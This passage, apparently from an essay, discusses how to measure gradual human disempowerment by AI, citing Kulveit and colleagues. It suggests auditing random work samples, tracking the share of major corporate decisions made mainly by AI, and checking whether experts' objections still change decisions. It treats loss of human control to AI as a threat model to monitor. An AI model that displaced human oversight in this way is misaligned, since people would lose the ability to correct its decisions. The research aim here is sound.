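The auditors would have to examine a random sample of work, because a group that has stopped looking for errors will report few of them. The experiment with a better AI would also give a first indication of how much people's effort changes when the AI improves.

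None of these results would settle whether humanity is losing control. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even as the economy grows and living standards rise, so prosperity would not be evidence against their argument. They propose tracking more direct signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and call for similar measures in research and education.

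One such measure for an expert community would be how often an expert's objection changes a decision. If experts objected to AI recommendations as often as before, and were right as often, but organisations followed the AI anyway, that would support the disempowerment argument even if the experts' network had not shrunk.
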